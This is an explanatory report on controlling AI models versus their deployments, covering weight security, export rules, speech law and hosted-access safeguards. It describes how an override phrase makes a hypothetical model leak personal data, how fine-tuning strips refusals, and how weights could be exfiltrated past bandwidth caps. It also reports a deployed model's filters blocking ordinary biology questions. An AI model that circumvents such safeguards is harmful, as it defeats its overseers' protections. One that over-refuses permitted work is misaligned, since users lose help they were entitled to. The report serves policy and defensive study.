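# Controlling an AI system and controlling its deployment: what each means and which one regulators can reach

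## Models, deployments and what it means to control them

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a file of numbers. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model, and a copy works as well as the original. A deployment is a particular setup for running that file, with its own users, machines, instructions, filters and permissions. The same model can have many deployments at once, run by different organisations under different rules. A government that wants to restrict an AI system can therefore act on the file or on a deployment, and a measure that works on one may have no effect on the other.

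### How a model works and how big it is

Engineers call the numbers in a model its weights, or parameters, and set them through training. A program feeds the model huge amounts of text, measures how badly it predicts each next piece, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this a huge number of times. The weights usually stay fixed after training ends.

To answer a prompt, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. Those lists pass through a long series of layers. In each layer, some of the weights determine how much each token's numbers draw on those of the other tokens, and other weights transform the result. The intermediate results, called activations, exist only while the calculation runs. The calculation ends with a score for every token the model could produce next. The software picks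 one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again for the following token. A setting called temperature governs how often the software picks a token other than the top-scoring one. The weights do not change during this process.

The size of the file follows from a short formula:

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

*Litespark Inference For CPUs* (2026) describes a small model with two billion parameters, which takes about 8 gigabytes at 32 bits per parameter. If each weight can have only three possible values, 2 bits are enough to store it, and the file shrinks to about 500 megabytes, which a phone can hold. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model, is much larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters. It takes 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. The 4-bit version fits on a portable drive, and a one-gigabit office connection could transfer it in a little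 over three hours. The company published the full weights in July 2026, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, so anyone may download, modify and run them.

Running a model that size is much harder than storing it. The weights have to sit in the fast memory of expensive chips, and according to *OneComp* (2026), a paper on model compression, the temporary data for long prompts or many simultaneous users can take up nearly as much memory as the weights. So a person can have a copy of a very large model and still be unable to use it without renting machines in a data centre.

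### Model, system, deployment

Lawyers and engineers have used "model" and "system" loosely. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy and standards documents and found that definitions of "AI model" were scarce and often circular, defining a model only as part of a system. They propose narrow definitions. A model consists of trained parameters plus the architecture, which specifies exactly how to calculate with them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that joins the parts.

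| Component | What it does | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and architecture | Turn an input into an output | Model |
| Fine-tuning adapter | Small set of extra trained weights that adjusts a frozen model | Model |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the operator places before each conversation | System |
| Retrieval database | Documents that the software looks up while answering | System |
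| Input and output filters | Block or alter text on its way in or out | System, though a filter with trained weights is a borderline case |
| User's prompt, activations | Data passing through | Neither |

Companies' labels don't reliably distinguish a model from the product built around it. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and has called the equivalent document a "system card" since GPT-4. Google's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also describes safety filtering in the product around the model.

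The boundary between a model and its deployment has already mattered in court. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app, of producing obscene materials for profit. They had built the app on another company's model and argued that the ability to write sexual content was inherent in that model. The court looked instead at the system prompts, safety settings and interaction design they had added. In a 2023 Italian case, by contrast, part of the complaint concerned the model's weights, but the order applied to the deployment. The data protection authority halted ChatGPT in Italy, partly because OpenAI had no proper legal basis for using personal data in training. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures and user-rights tools, and never said publicly whether it had removed the data.

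A deployment consists of an AI system together with who uses it, where and on what terms. A developer's internal deployments can differ greatly from its public ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts public versions of models, which have refusal training, content filters and usage restrictions, with internal "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request and may have permission to execute code or launch training runs. A version without refusal training has different weights, so these versions differ as models as well as deployments. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are a clearer example of a difference in deployment because they are the same model.

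### Four levels at which someone can act

- Weights. The developer trains them and decides whether to keep, sell or publish them. Anyone else who obtains a copy, a thief included, can act at this level too, for instance by training the model further.
- Hosted access. The model runs on someone's computers and users reach it through an app or an API, a programming interface. The host, which may be the developer or a cloud company, can admit users and cut them off.
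- Deployment context. This covers the instructions, filters, tools, data and permissions around the model. The developer sets some of them, and so do the companies that build products on the model or put those products to work.
- Downstream use. Here people act on what the system produces: an employee relies on a summary, or a customer receives a refusal.

A model need not pass through all four levels. Someone who downloads published weights skips hosted access. The weights level also does not determine what happens at the levels below it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) observes that companies build anything from a language-learning app to a legal assistant from the same model. Policymakers have begun to take an interest in the deployment context itself. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) found that both a US executive order and the EU's code of practice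 for general-purpose AI treat system-level instructions as something to govern, although researchers disagree about how reliably such instructions work.

The names for the actors vary, which causes confusion. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, a "provider" develops a system and puts it on the market. A "deployer" uses the system "under its authority", as the Act is quoted in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reads the Act as distinguishing the provider of a model, the provider of a system and the deployer. In plainer terms, these are the developer, who trains the model; the downstream developer, who modifies it or builds on it; and the deployer, who uses the result for its own purpose. One company can hold all three roles at once.

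### Three meanings of control

Someone who speaks of controlling an AI model may mean shaping how it tends to behave. Developers do this mainly through training, and a model that has learned to refuse certain requests carries the tendency wherever the file goes, until somebody trains it out. The speaker may instead mean deciding who can run the model and how. Or the word may refer to legal authority over the people who make those decisions, which is what a court or a ministry has. (Safety researchers also use "AI control" as a term of art for technical measures meant to hold even if a model tries to subvert them.)

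An organisation often has one kind of control without the others. A developer that publishes its model's weights has shaped the model's behaviour but no longer decides who runs it. A cloud company can decide who gets access to a model it had no part in training. A government may have authority over both companies but be unable to alter either model's weights.

*Aligning the model was never going to govern it*, an opinion piece in The Next Web, argues that good behaviour is a disposition in the model's weights, whereas the facts an auditor needs (who used which model, on what data, under whose policy) belong to a particular deployment, so training cannot supply them. This is right about records, but the piece goes too far when it concludes that enforcement has to sit outside the model. *Regulating AI Agents* gives the counterexample of a model that can reproduce sensitive training data. Limiting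 that ability once, in the model, is more reliable than asking every downstream developer to build an overlapping safeguard.

### Five powers

What an actor can do about a model comes down to five powers:

- to observe, which means seeing who uses the model, what they ask and what it produces or does;
- to change the weights or the system around them, so that later behaviour differs;
- to refuse a user or a request before the model acts on it;
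- to stop a run, an account or a whole service that is already under way;
- to recall copies in other people's hands, by getting them back or making them unusable.

Alder is an imaginary model with 70 billion parameters, which at 16 bits each make a 140-gigabyte file. Its developer offers Alder to the public through an app that runs on the developer's servers. The developer also supplies a copy to an insurer, which uses it to draft decisions on claims. The insurer runs this copy on machines in its own building, with no link back to the developer. Then a researcher discovers a phrase that overrides Alder's training and makes it disclose personal details from whatever documents it is processing.

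| Power | App on the developer's servers | Copy on the insurer's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | The developer can search its logs for the phrase | Only the insurer sees the prompts; the developer knows what the insurer reports |
| Change | The developer can add a filter quickly and swap in retrained weights later | The developer can offer new weights; the insurer decides whether to install them, and can add filters or retrain Alder itself |
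| Refuse | The developer can block any request or account | The insurer decides which staff may ask what |
| Stop | The developer can close the app for everyone | The insurer can switch off its machines; the developer cannot |
| Recall | No copy has left, so there is nothing to recall | The developer can demand deletion under the contract but cannot check every backup |

The weights are identical in both columns. Every difference in the table comes from where the copy is and who runs the machines.

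These powers can also be partial. The insurer is free to retrain Alder but may employ nobody who knows how. A developer that has promised customers not to keep logs has given up some of its power to observe. If the insurer had used the app instead of buying a copy, it could have done little more than stop its own use. Publishing a model's weights gives the powers in the right-hand column to an unknown number of holders, who need not have signed anything beyond a licence. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that misuse is harder to prevent and trace when a model's weights are open.

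### Control and oversight

Laws often require "human oversight" of AI without specifying what a human must be able to do. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, tried to fix this by separating oversight from control. They took Edward Herman's definition of control, "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", from research on company boards. In the same literature, oversight means watching what others do. Applied to AI, control covers operational measures that people take before or while a system runs to prevent a failure. Oversight involves reviewing past events or working through management and policy to detect failures, correct them or encourage people to avoid future ones.

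A red team, which attacks a system before release to find its faults, performs oversight, while a filter that engineers add in response to its findings is a control. An alarm that flags odd behaviour prevents harm only if the person it alerts can intervene. Manheim and Homewood conclude that any oversight meant to prevent harm depends on control. An actor who has only the power to observe, out of the five powers, can document harm but not prevent it.

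Manheim and Homewood argue that control requires either limits defined in advance or a human who can judge in real time what to allow. A fuel-injection pump works too fast for a human to supervise, but its engineers know its whole environment and can program the limits. A general-purpose AI system has no such closed environment. Putting a person in the loop helps only if that person has the time, understanding and freedom to decide otherwise, and they warn that many such arrangements are only a formality. They think no existing method is enough to control some systems.

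Whether a control counts as part of a system also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. They give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. A manager can describe it as a machine under outside oversight, or as a single system with a human control inside it. They reason similarly that if a user fine-tunes a language model to undo its refusals, the developer did have a control, and the user circumvented it.

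Whether a user can do that depends heavily on who holds the weights, and Manheim and Homewood say little about this. In one short paragraph, they concede that developers of open-weight chatbots will generally have no oversight when others deploy them, and that fine-tuning can bypass the controls. They think releasing such a model can still be reasonable if the developer can argue that misuse is impossible, is not the developer's responsibility, or is small compared with the benefits. Their template for documenting a safeguard has entries for its timing, the human involvement, the conditions that make it feasible and the ways it can fail, but none for who holds the model. A filter on a hosted service and the same filter shipped with a downloadable model could therefore be documented in almost the same way, although anyone who downloads the model can delete the filter. A careful author would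 mention this under failure modes, but the template doesn't require it.

### Meaningful human control

A different account comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which campaigners and governments demanded "meaningful human control" over the use of force without agreeing on what the phrase meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives it a philosophical basis. The paper starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. It extends this theory from one person's mind to a machine together with the people around it, and arrives at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

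Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans, and to the facts on which those reasons bear. This means that if the reasons or the facts had been different, the system's behaviour would have changed to match. One illustration is a program that distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies with great success, but turned out to be detecting the snow behind the wolves. Because it tracked the snow rather than the animal, it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

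The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for it. Responsibility for a drunk-driving crash similarly traces back to the decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how the condition can fail even when everyone acts in good faith. A weapon's programmers know its limits but regard its use as the commanders' business. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. The weapon is outside meaningful human control because nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility.

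This account covers more than a list of powers does. The insurer can switch Alder off at any moment, but that ability is worth little if nobody there can tell when Alder is going wrong. Someone can also satisfy both of the account's conditions and still act badly, as when a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack.

Turning the conditions into engineering has been slow. *Meaningful human control* (2021), which sought properties that designers could build towards, noted that tracking and tracing were still high-level requirements. Agents, meaning AI systems that plan and act over many steps, make this harder. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), such a system can follow the immediate reasons behind a task perfectly and still fail to follow the more distant ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had deliberately left open whose reasons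 count, allowing for those of designers, operators and legislators. That is a large gap for a model with many deployments, because people may want quite different things from it, as Alder's developer, the insurer and the person whose claim is rejected may.

The 2018 account does not address copies or custody, an omission that particularly affects the tracing condition. As worded, the condition requires understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain that it also ensures there are people able and motivated to prevent unwanted outcomes. Understanding and ability can plausibly go together for a weapon that stays in an army's hands, given good training. Publishing a model's weights separates them, because an engineer at the developer may understand the model thoroughly and accept blame for what it does, but be unable to stop a copy on a stranger's computer.

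### Rules and the powers they presuppose

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) examined the UK's rules for online platforms and financial services, data protection law and the EU's AI Act, and found a shared assumption that whoever the law binds knows the risks of an activity and can control them. In the AI supply chain, that knowledge and control are divided among several parties. Developers know their models' weaknesses but cannot foresee every use. The companies that adapt a model work closest to the setting where harm occurs, but they are often smaller and less technically capable. Users know their own purposes best but may never hear of faults that others found earlier. Commercial secrecy stops some of this information from being shared, and some risks arise only from the combination of parts, so no supplier could have reported them.

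A rule fails if the party it binds lacks whichever of the five powers the rule presupposes. A duty on Alder's developer to log every prompt would work for the app but achieve nothing for the insurer's copy. The insurer can meet the AI Act's duty on deployers to suspend a high-risk system when they have reason to think it poses a risk, because it can switch its copy off. It probably lacks the skill to meet a duty to remove personal data from the weights. Sometimes no party fits the rule's description. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that when a deployer chains together several companies' systems through tools of its own choosing, the chain as a whole has no "provider" in the AI Act's sense.

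*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering who holds each layer of a system, from computing hardware to records, and holding liable whoever controls the layer that failed. A company would not be liable for layers it cannot control merely because it owns the finished product.

The test is compatible with strict responsibility, under which the law often deliberately holds people responsible for results they could not steer. Strict responsibility presupposes only that they could have refrained from using the system. When the Dutch tax authority's scoring system wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters, the authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument, holding that whoever deploys such a system and uses its output takes responsibility for it. The ruling is sound, since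 the authority could always have chosen not to use the system. Reed and colleagues add that strict rules tend to soften in practice into something like due diligence, because regulators seldom punish an isolated failure by an organisation that followed their guidance.

A rule aimed at the right party works only if the regulator can reach that party. Reach here means the ability to find the responsible actor, bind it by law, check compliance and so change what happens. It often stops at a border. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, point out that most countries have no major model developer and that small states struggle to enforce their rules against powerful companies abroad, but can reach the people and assets of a local deployer. For most governments, the company they can take to court is therefore not the one that can change the model's weights.

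## Controlling weights that the developer keeps private

While a developer has the only copy of a model's weights, everyone else must use the model on machines that the developer runs or has chosen. The developer can therefore observe, refuse and stop use, and nobody else can change the model. A theft ends this arrangement. If someone stole Alder's weights, the developer would have as little power over the thief's copy as over the insurer's, and it would have no contract with the thief to enforce.

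A thief copies the weights and leaves the original in place, so the developer's service keeps running. SecurityWeek points out that the developer may never notice the theft. Even a court cannot be sure of recovering every copy. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, counted at least one and arguably two leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

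RAND concentrated on weights rather than a model's other ingredients for two reasons. First, weights contain the results of all the money and work that went into training, which reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and needs only the architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated to cost under half a cent per thousand tokens. Second, weights are easier to guard. An engineer can memorise an architecture, and much training data comes from public sources, but nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers. Most staff can also do their jobs without reading the weights directly.

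Securing the weights does not protect the know-how behind them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that this knowledge is spread across code, documents and people, and that a brief conversation can pass some of it on. A rival that learns it still has to pay for training. Securing the weights also does not prevent distillation, which needs only a model's outputs.

### How long a copy takes to leave

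A model with 250 billion parameters at 16 bits each makes a 500-gigabyte file. The time to send it is:

seconds = bytes × 8 ÷ link speed in bits per second

Transferring 500 GB of weights over a 1 Gbit/s link would take about 67 minutes (500 billion bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 1 billion bits per second = 4,000 seconds). A security team that reviews its alerts every morning would probably be too late to stop the transfer.

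Because the file is large, the developer can protect it by capping how much data may leave the machines that hold it. RAND suggested a yearly cap of less than 1 percent of the weights' size for researchers who run their own code on the weights. For a stricter set-up, it suggested a yearly cap of about 5 percent for all connections combined, enforced by hardware such as a low-bandwidth cable.

| Limit on outgoing data | Full file (500 GB) | 4-bit version (125 GB) |
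|---|---|---|
| Only the 1 Gbit/s link itself | 67 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 5 percent of the full file a year (25 GB) | 20 years | 5 years |
| 1 percent of the full file a year (5 GB) | 100 years | 25 years |

The last column matters because a thief may not need the whole file. RAND noted that 4-bit versions perform decently and that even a quarter of some models' weights might provide dangerous capabilities. It therefore advised developers to set caps as if the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size. The 5 percent cap then allows 2.5 gigabytes a year, and at that rate extracting the 4-bit version would take 50 years.

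One of RAND's own illustrations is much looser than this. Each approved researcher might have a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, with a limit of perhaps 50 accounts. Extracting 500 gigabytes would take almost 42 years through one account, but only ten months through all 50.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about caps. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Differences in scale help to explain the dispute. An allowance of 25 gigabytes a year is about 800 bytes a second, or roughly 200 tokens of English text a second. That is plenty for one research machine but far too little for a data centre that answers thousands of customers at once. A public service would have to divide its machines into many small protected units, each with its own cap, or allow more traffic and watch for unusual flows.

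Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes a version of the monitoring approach in which the company's systems can block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is removing weights. In May 2025, Anthropic expected its bandwidth limits to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to remove the weights before detection, which implies that they were not yet that low.

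### RAND's five security levels

A cap on network traffic won't stop someone from stealing a disk, so a developer needs many kinds of protection. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, among others, and catalogued 38 ways to attack weights. It defined five security levels, from SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should withstand. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

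| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption, access logs, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, monitoring of all copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central copies, no direct reading of weights, several people's approval for each new copy |
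| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware caps on outgoing data, encryption while the model runs |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation except for production use, eight independent layers of defence |

SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND called them one of the biggest risks at that level. SL3 deals with them largely by reducing how many people can access the weights. As a benchmark, RAND suggested that at most 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights with capped output, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. Some experts thought weights could not be secure unless access fell to the low tens of people, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical.

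The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the higher levels. Opinions ranged from the view that SL3 would be enough against any attacker to the view that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. RAND also assumed that the attacking state was foreign. Weights would be much harder to protect from the developer's own government if it were willing to use its domestic powers against the company.

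Confidential computing, a measure with overwhelming support, keeps weights encrypted until they are inside a protected part of the chip, which also holds the key. If it worked fully, a customer could run a model on its own premises without being able to read the weights, and the developer would keep some custody of the copy it had handed over. The versions available for AI chips in 2024 did not protect against physical attacks, which a customer hosting the machine would be well placed to attempt.

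### What developers disclose

In May 2025 Anthropic began applying its own standard, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), to a model. Anthropic said that the security part of the standard protected weights against non-state attackers, but did not claim that it would stop a state. That target is close to RAND's SL3, though meeting one standard does not prove that a company meets the other. The measures included caps on outgoing traffic, controls on the software that staff devices can run, and two-party authorisation for certain actions.

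It is hard to tell how other developers compare. *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and closed weights, said the level the labs had reached was "not publicly stated anywhere", so the speaker gave a personal estimate. The talk also mentioned that researchers sometimes still kept weights on laptops, which would fail SL2. The newsletter *Securing AI from exfiltration*, by multipliercg, describes the SL5 Task Force, which is prototyping a version of SL5 for AI companies to adopt.

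A regulator that relies on developers to keep their weights private cannot see most of the protection it depends on. It could require developers to state which attackers their defences should stop and to let independent testers check them. RAND already recommends outside testing from security level 2 (SL2) upwards.

### The export rule that never took effect

The United States came within two days of enforcing export controls on model weights. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It added a new entry, 4E091, to the export control list, covering the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models with both civilian and military uses. The bureau cited intelligence assessments that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction,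 support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. These would have been the first export controls on model weights, according to the law firm Steptoe in *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*.

Putting an item on the list lets the government require a licence before a company sends it abroad, for instance to a foreign customer. This suits closed weights, because they have a known holder who can apply for the licence. It does little about theft, because it relies on whoever is sending the weights abroad to apply.

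Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the bureau announced that it was withdrawing the rule and would not enforce it (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). It objected to the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with countries that the rule had placed in a second tier. It promised a replacement.

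The entry for weights disappeared with the rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a listing was therefore unlikely to be the basis for the June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Commerce instead sent the company a letter imposing a licence requirement on those two models. The essay considers access to the weights themselves a fairly easy case because it is probably a "release" of technology, which can count as an export even if the recipient is a foreign national inside the United States. It is much less clear whether remote use of a model counts as an export.

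By October 2026 the Trump administration had a wider framework, which *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described as a de facto licensing system for AI models. The administration had not published the framework, so it was not even clear which models it covered.

### Are weights speech?

Licensing raises a constitutional problem in the United States if the licensed item is speech. Courts regard a requirement to get official permission before speaking as a prior restraint, which they treat with special suspicion. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that nobody can yet say whether weights are speech, but that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections.

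US law already has a model for such protections. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a censor must grant a licence or go to court within a short, fixed period, that the censor must prove its case, and that the court must decide promptly. Including similar rules in a licensing regime for weights would require some extra procedure from the government, but it would give the regime a better chance of surviving if a court later decided that weights are speech.

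Films are an imperfect comparison, though, because a film that a censor wrongly delays can still open later, while nobody can get weights back once officials wrongly allow a developer to release them. Automatic approval after a missed deadline would therefore be a dangerous safeguard for weights. It would be safer to keep the restriction in place briefly while the government defends it before a judge.

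People who think weights are speech often begin with *Bernstein*, a case about export licences for encryption code. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that source code was speech and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, but the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Rozenshtein (2024) replies in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights are mainly instructions for machines.

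Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, written in 2024 about a California safety bill, argues in reply that weights fail the Supreme Court's test for expressive conduct because no human writes them and no human can read them. The test requires a particular message that an audience would probably understand. The essay adds that a safety rule restricts weights because of what they do. Even if weights were partly expressive, courts would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, which allows a rule that serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts no more speech than that interest requires. The essay compares such a rule to a ban on fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it also stops protesters from burning effigies.

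The fact that people can't read weights doesn't by itself settle whether the First Amendment protects them. People can't read the raw numbers in a digital music file either, but the First Amendment protects the song. A better distinction is that a music file reproduces something a person composed, while weights can produce countless texts that nobody had in mind.

That distinction has drawn two main responses. Another essay in Lawfare contends that language models are a form of "pure speech", because they are models of expressive activity, and that restrictions on them should face strict scrutiny, the most demanding test. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, defends a narrower position about outputs and editorial choices, arguing that the First Amendment protects a company's decisions about training data, alignment objectives and guardrails much as it protects an editor's. Barthold's argument is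 persuasive when a government objects to a model's opinions, and writers on the other side agree that a law against AI criticism of the government would be unconstitutional. The argument is weaker against a rule about whether a model can help to build a biological weapon.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, but they conclude that restricting open release or API access would still be an administrative prior restraint. This supports Vagle's caution, because a legislator who accepts the argument that weights are not speech would still have reason to include the safeguards.

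The dispute has little bearing on security rules. A developer that wants to keep its weights secret isn't trying to express anything by sharing them, so requiring it to guard them better doesn't restrict anyone's speech. The constitutional risk is higher when the developer wants to publish its weights. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

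### What a regulator gains and cannot see

Few organisations can afford to train the most capable models, so a regulator concerned with private weights needs to deal with only a few companies. Before the public has used a model or a customer has received a copy, the regulator can require a level of security, inspect the sites where the weights are stored and require its approval for any transfer. An order to remove a dangerous ability from the weights is also most effective at this stage, because after a leak it would fix only the developer's own copies.

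An inspector could learn very little about what a model can do from the weights file alone. The 2024 Lawfare essay on the California bill observed that leading specialists had needed months and a lot of computing power just to begin to understand a medium-sized model. An inspector therefore has to run the model and test it, and the results will depend partly on the instructions and tools it is given. An inspector who compared the weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would not learn how the restrictions on the two products differ or who has used them.

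## Controlling a model through hosted access

Millions of people can use a model whose weights stay private, because they only send text to a server and get text back. The provider, who runs the service, can act on a request at several points between its arrival and the answer, and for some time afterwards.

### The path of a request

Suppose a programmer uses Alder, the imaginary model from earlier, through its developer's app, and asks why a company's login page rejects correct passwords. Services differ in their details, but the request will go through roughly these steps:

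1. Account check. The service confirms that the account is valid, may use Alder and has not exceeded its quota. The provider can refuse the request here without running the model at all.
2. Input filter. A classifier, a smaller AI model that sorts text into categories, scores the prompt for signs of misuse. If the score is too high, the provider can refuse the request or pass it to a weaker model.
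3. Model. Alder calculates an answer from the prompt and the provider's standing instructions. The provider has the power to change both the instructions and the weights, for every user at once.
4. Tool calls. To investigate the login page, Alder has to produce commands that other software carries out, such as opening a file or running a test. The provider can refuse a command or stop the task halfway if that software runs on its own servers. If it runs on the programmer's computer, much of this power passes to the programmer.
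5. Output filter. Another classifier scores the answer as it appears, so the provider can stop it partway through.
6. Logging. The service records the prompt, the answer and the account, which gives the provider the power to observe.
7. Later review. Software, and sometimes an employee, searches the records for patterns that no single request would show. This is observation too, and the findings can lead the provider to change a filter.
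8. Suspension. The provider can stop one account or the whole service.

The provider cannot take back an answer, though. If Alder has already given someone working attack code, suspending that person's account will not get the code back.

### The case for structured access

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued that AI researchers should ask how to arrange access to a model. Until then, they had mainly debated whether to publish models or withhold them. A model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use without having a copy, so a developer can let people use a model without releasing it.

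Publishing only part of the information doesn't give a developer the same control as hosted access. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to generate any. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it for any purpose. The researchers could not have allowed only the good uses by publishing more or less information. They also had no way to take the information back or to stop recipients from passing it on.

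Structured access limits who may use a model and for what purpose. It also has to prevent users from modifying or reproducing the model, because otherwise they could remove the limits. Shevlane thought developers could in principle build both protections into software that runs on a customer's machine, but that this would be difficult. Keeping the model on the developer's own servers makes both much easier to enforce. OpenAI's early rules for GPT-3 treated extracting keywords from a passage as generally safe, banned spam and left social media posts to case-by-case review. If a company had permission to build a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions, OpenAI could in theory notice from the prompts when the chatbot began to answer other questions.

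Under hosted access, users can't freely adapt the model or study its workings. Shevlane suggested that developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model under supervision, and that they run outside researchers' tests on the weights and send back the results. Because small laboratories might not be able to afford hosting, he also proposed a shared platform with its own experts to decide who gets access to what.

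One objection to hosted access is that it concentrates power in the developer, which has a commercial interest in its decisions and may not have to account for them. Shevlane first answered that governments can regulate access, much as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. He also doubted that publishing a model spreads power as widely as people assume, because people can use a published model freely but have no say in how others use it. Some tools also mostly help people who are already powerful. Making handcuffs widely available, for example, does not give everyone the power of arrest.

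The handcuffs comparison works for workplace surveillance software, which employees can hardly use against their employer, but less well for a general-purpose model, which a tenant can use against a landlord's lawyers. The answer about regulation is better, but it depends on governments making the rules. Until they do, developers set their own, and they have moved away from the GPT-3 approach of approving applications one at a time. Anthropic now admits almost anyone to its main services, relies on automatic filters to catch misuse, and vets only users who want its models' most dangerous abilities.

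### One model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Both run on the same underlying model. Classifiers on Fable 5 screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the service informs the user. Anthropic said that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions and that in the rest Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

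The defenders get Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity filters, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cybersecurity ones. The company can thus make a new deployment for each group it trusts with a particular capability, without training a new model.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly Anthropic's position had changed. Less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model of this class, and had let only a handful of organisations use Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to the Preview or somewhat stronger, so the case for releasing it publicly rested on better safeguards.

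Those safeguards include what Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". A classifier has to separate harmless requests from harmful ones, but many requests are ambiguous. Someone who asks for help finding a flaw in a program may want to repair it or to exploit it. Anthropic blocks the ambiguous requests and, as a margin, also blocks requests that are probably harmless. If an attacker finds a wording that gets slightly past the filter, the answer will probably still be harmless. For Fable 5, the company made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

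Because of this margin, users had questions blocked, especially in biology. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, including ordinary ones about symptoms and laboratory results. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), in August the company rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should block and retrained it, which cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85 percent. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then Opus 5. A provider can therefore greatly change what users can do without changing the main model. After the update, doctors could use Fable 5 for clinical questions that it had not been allowed to answer in June.

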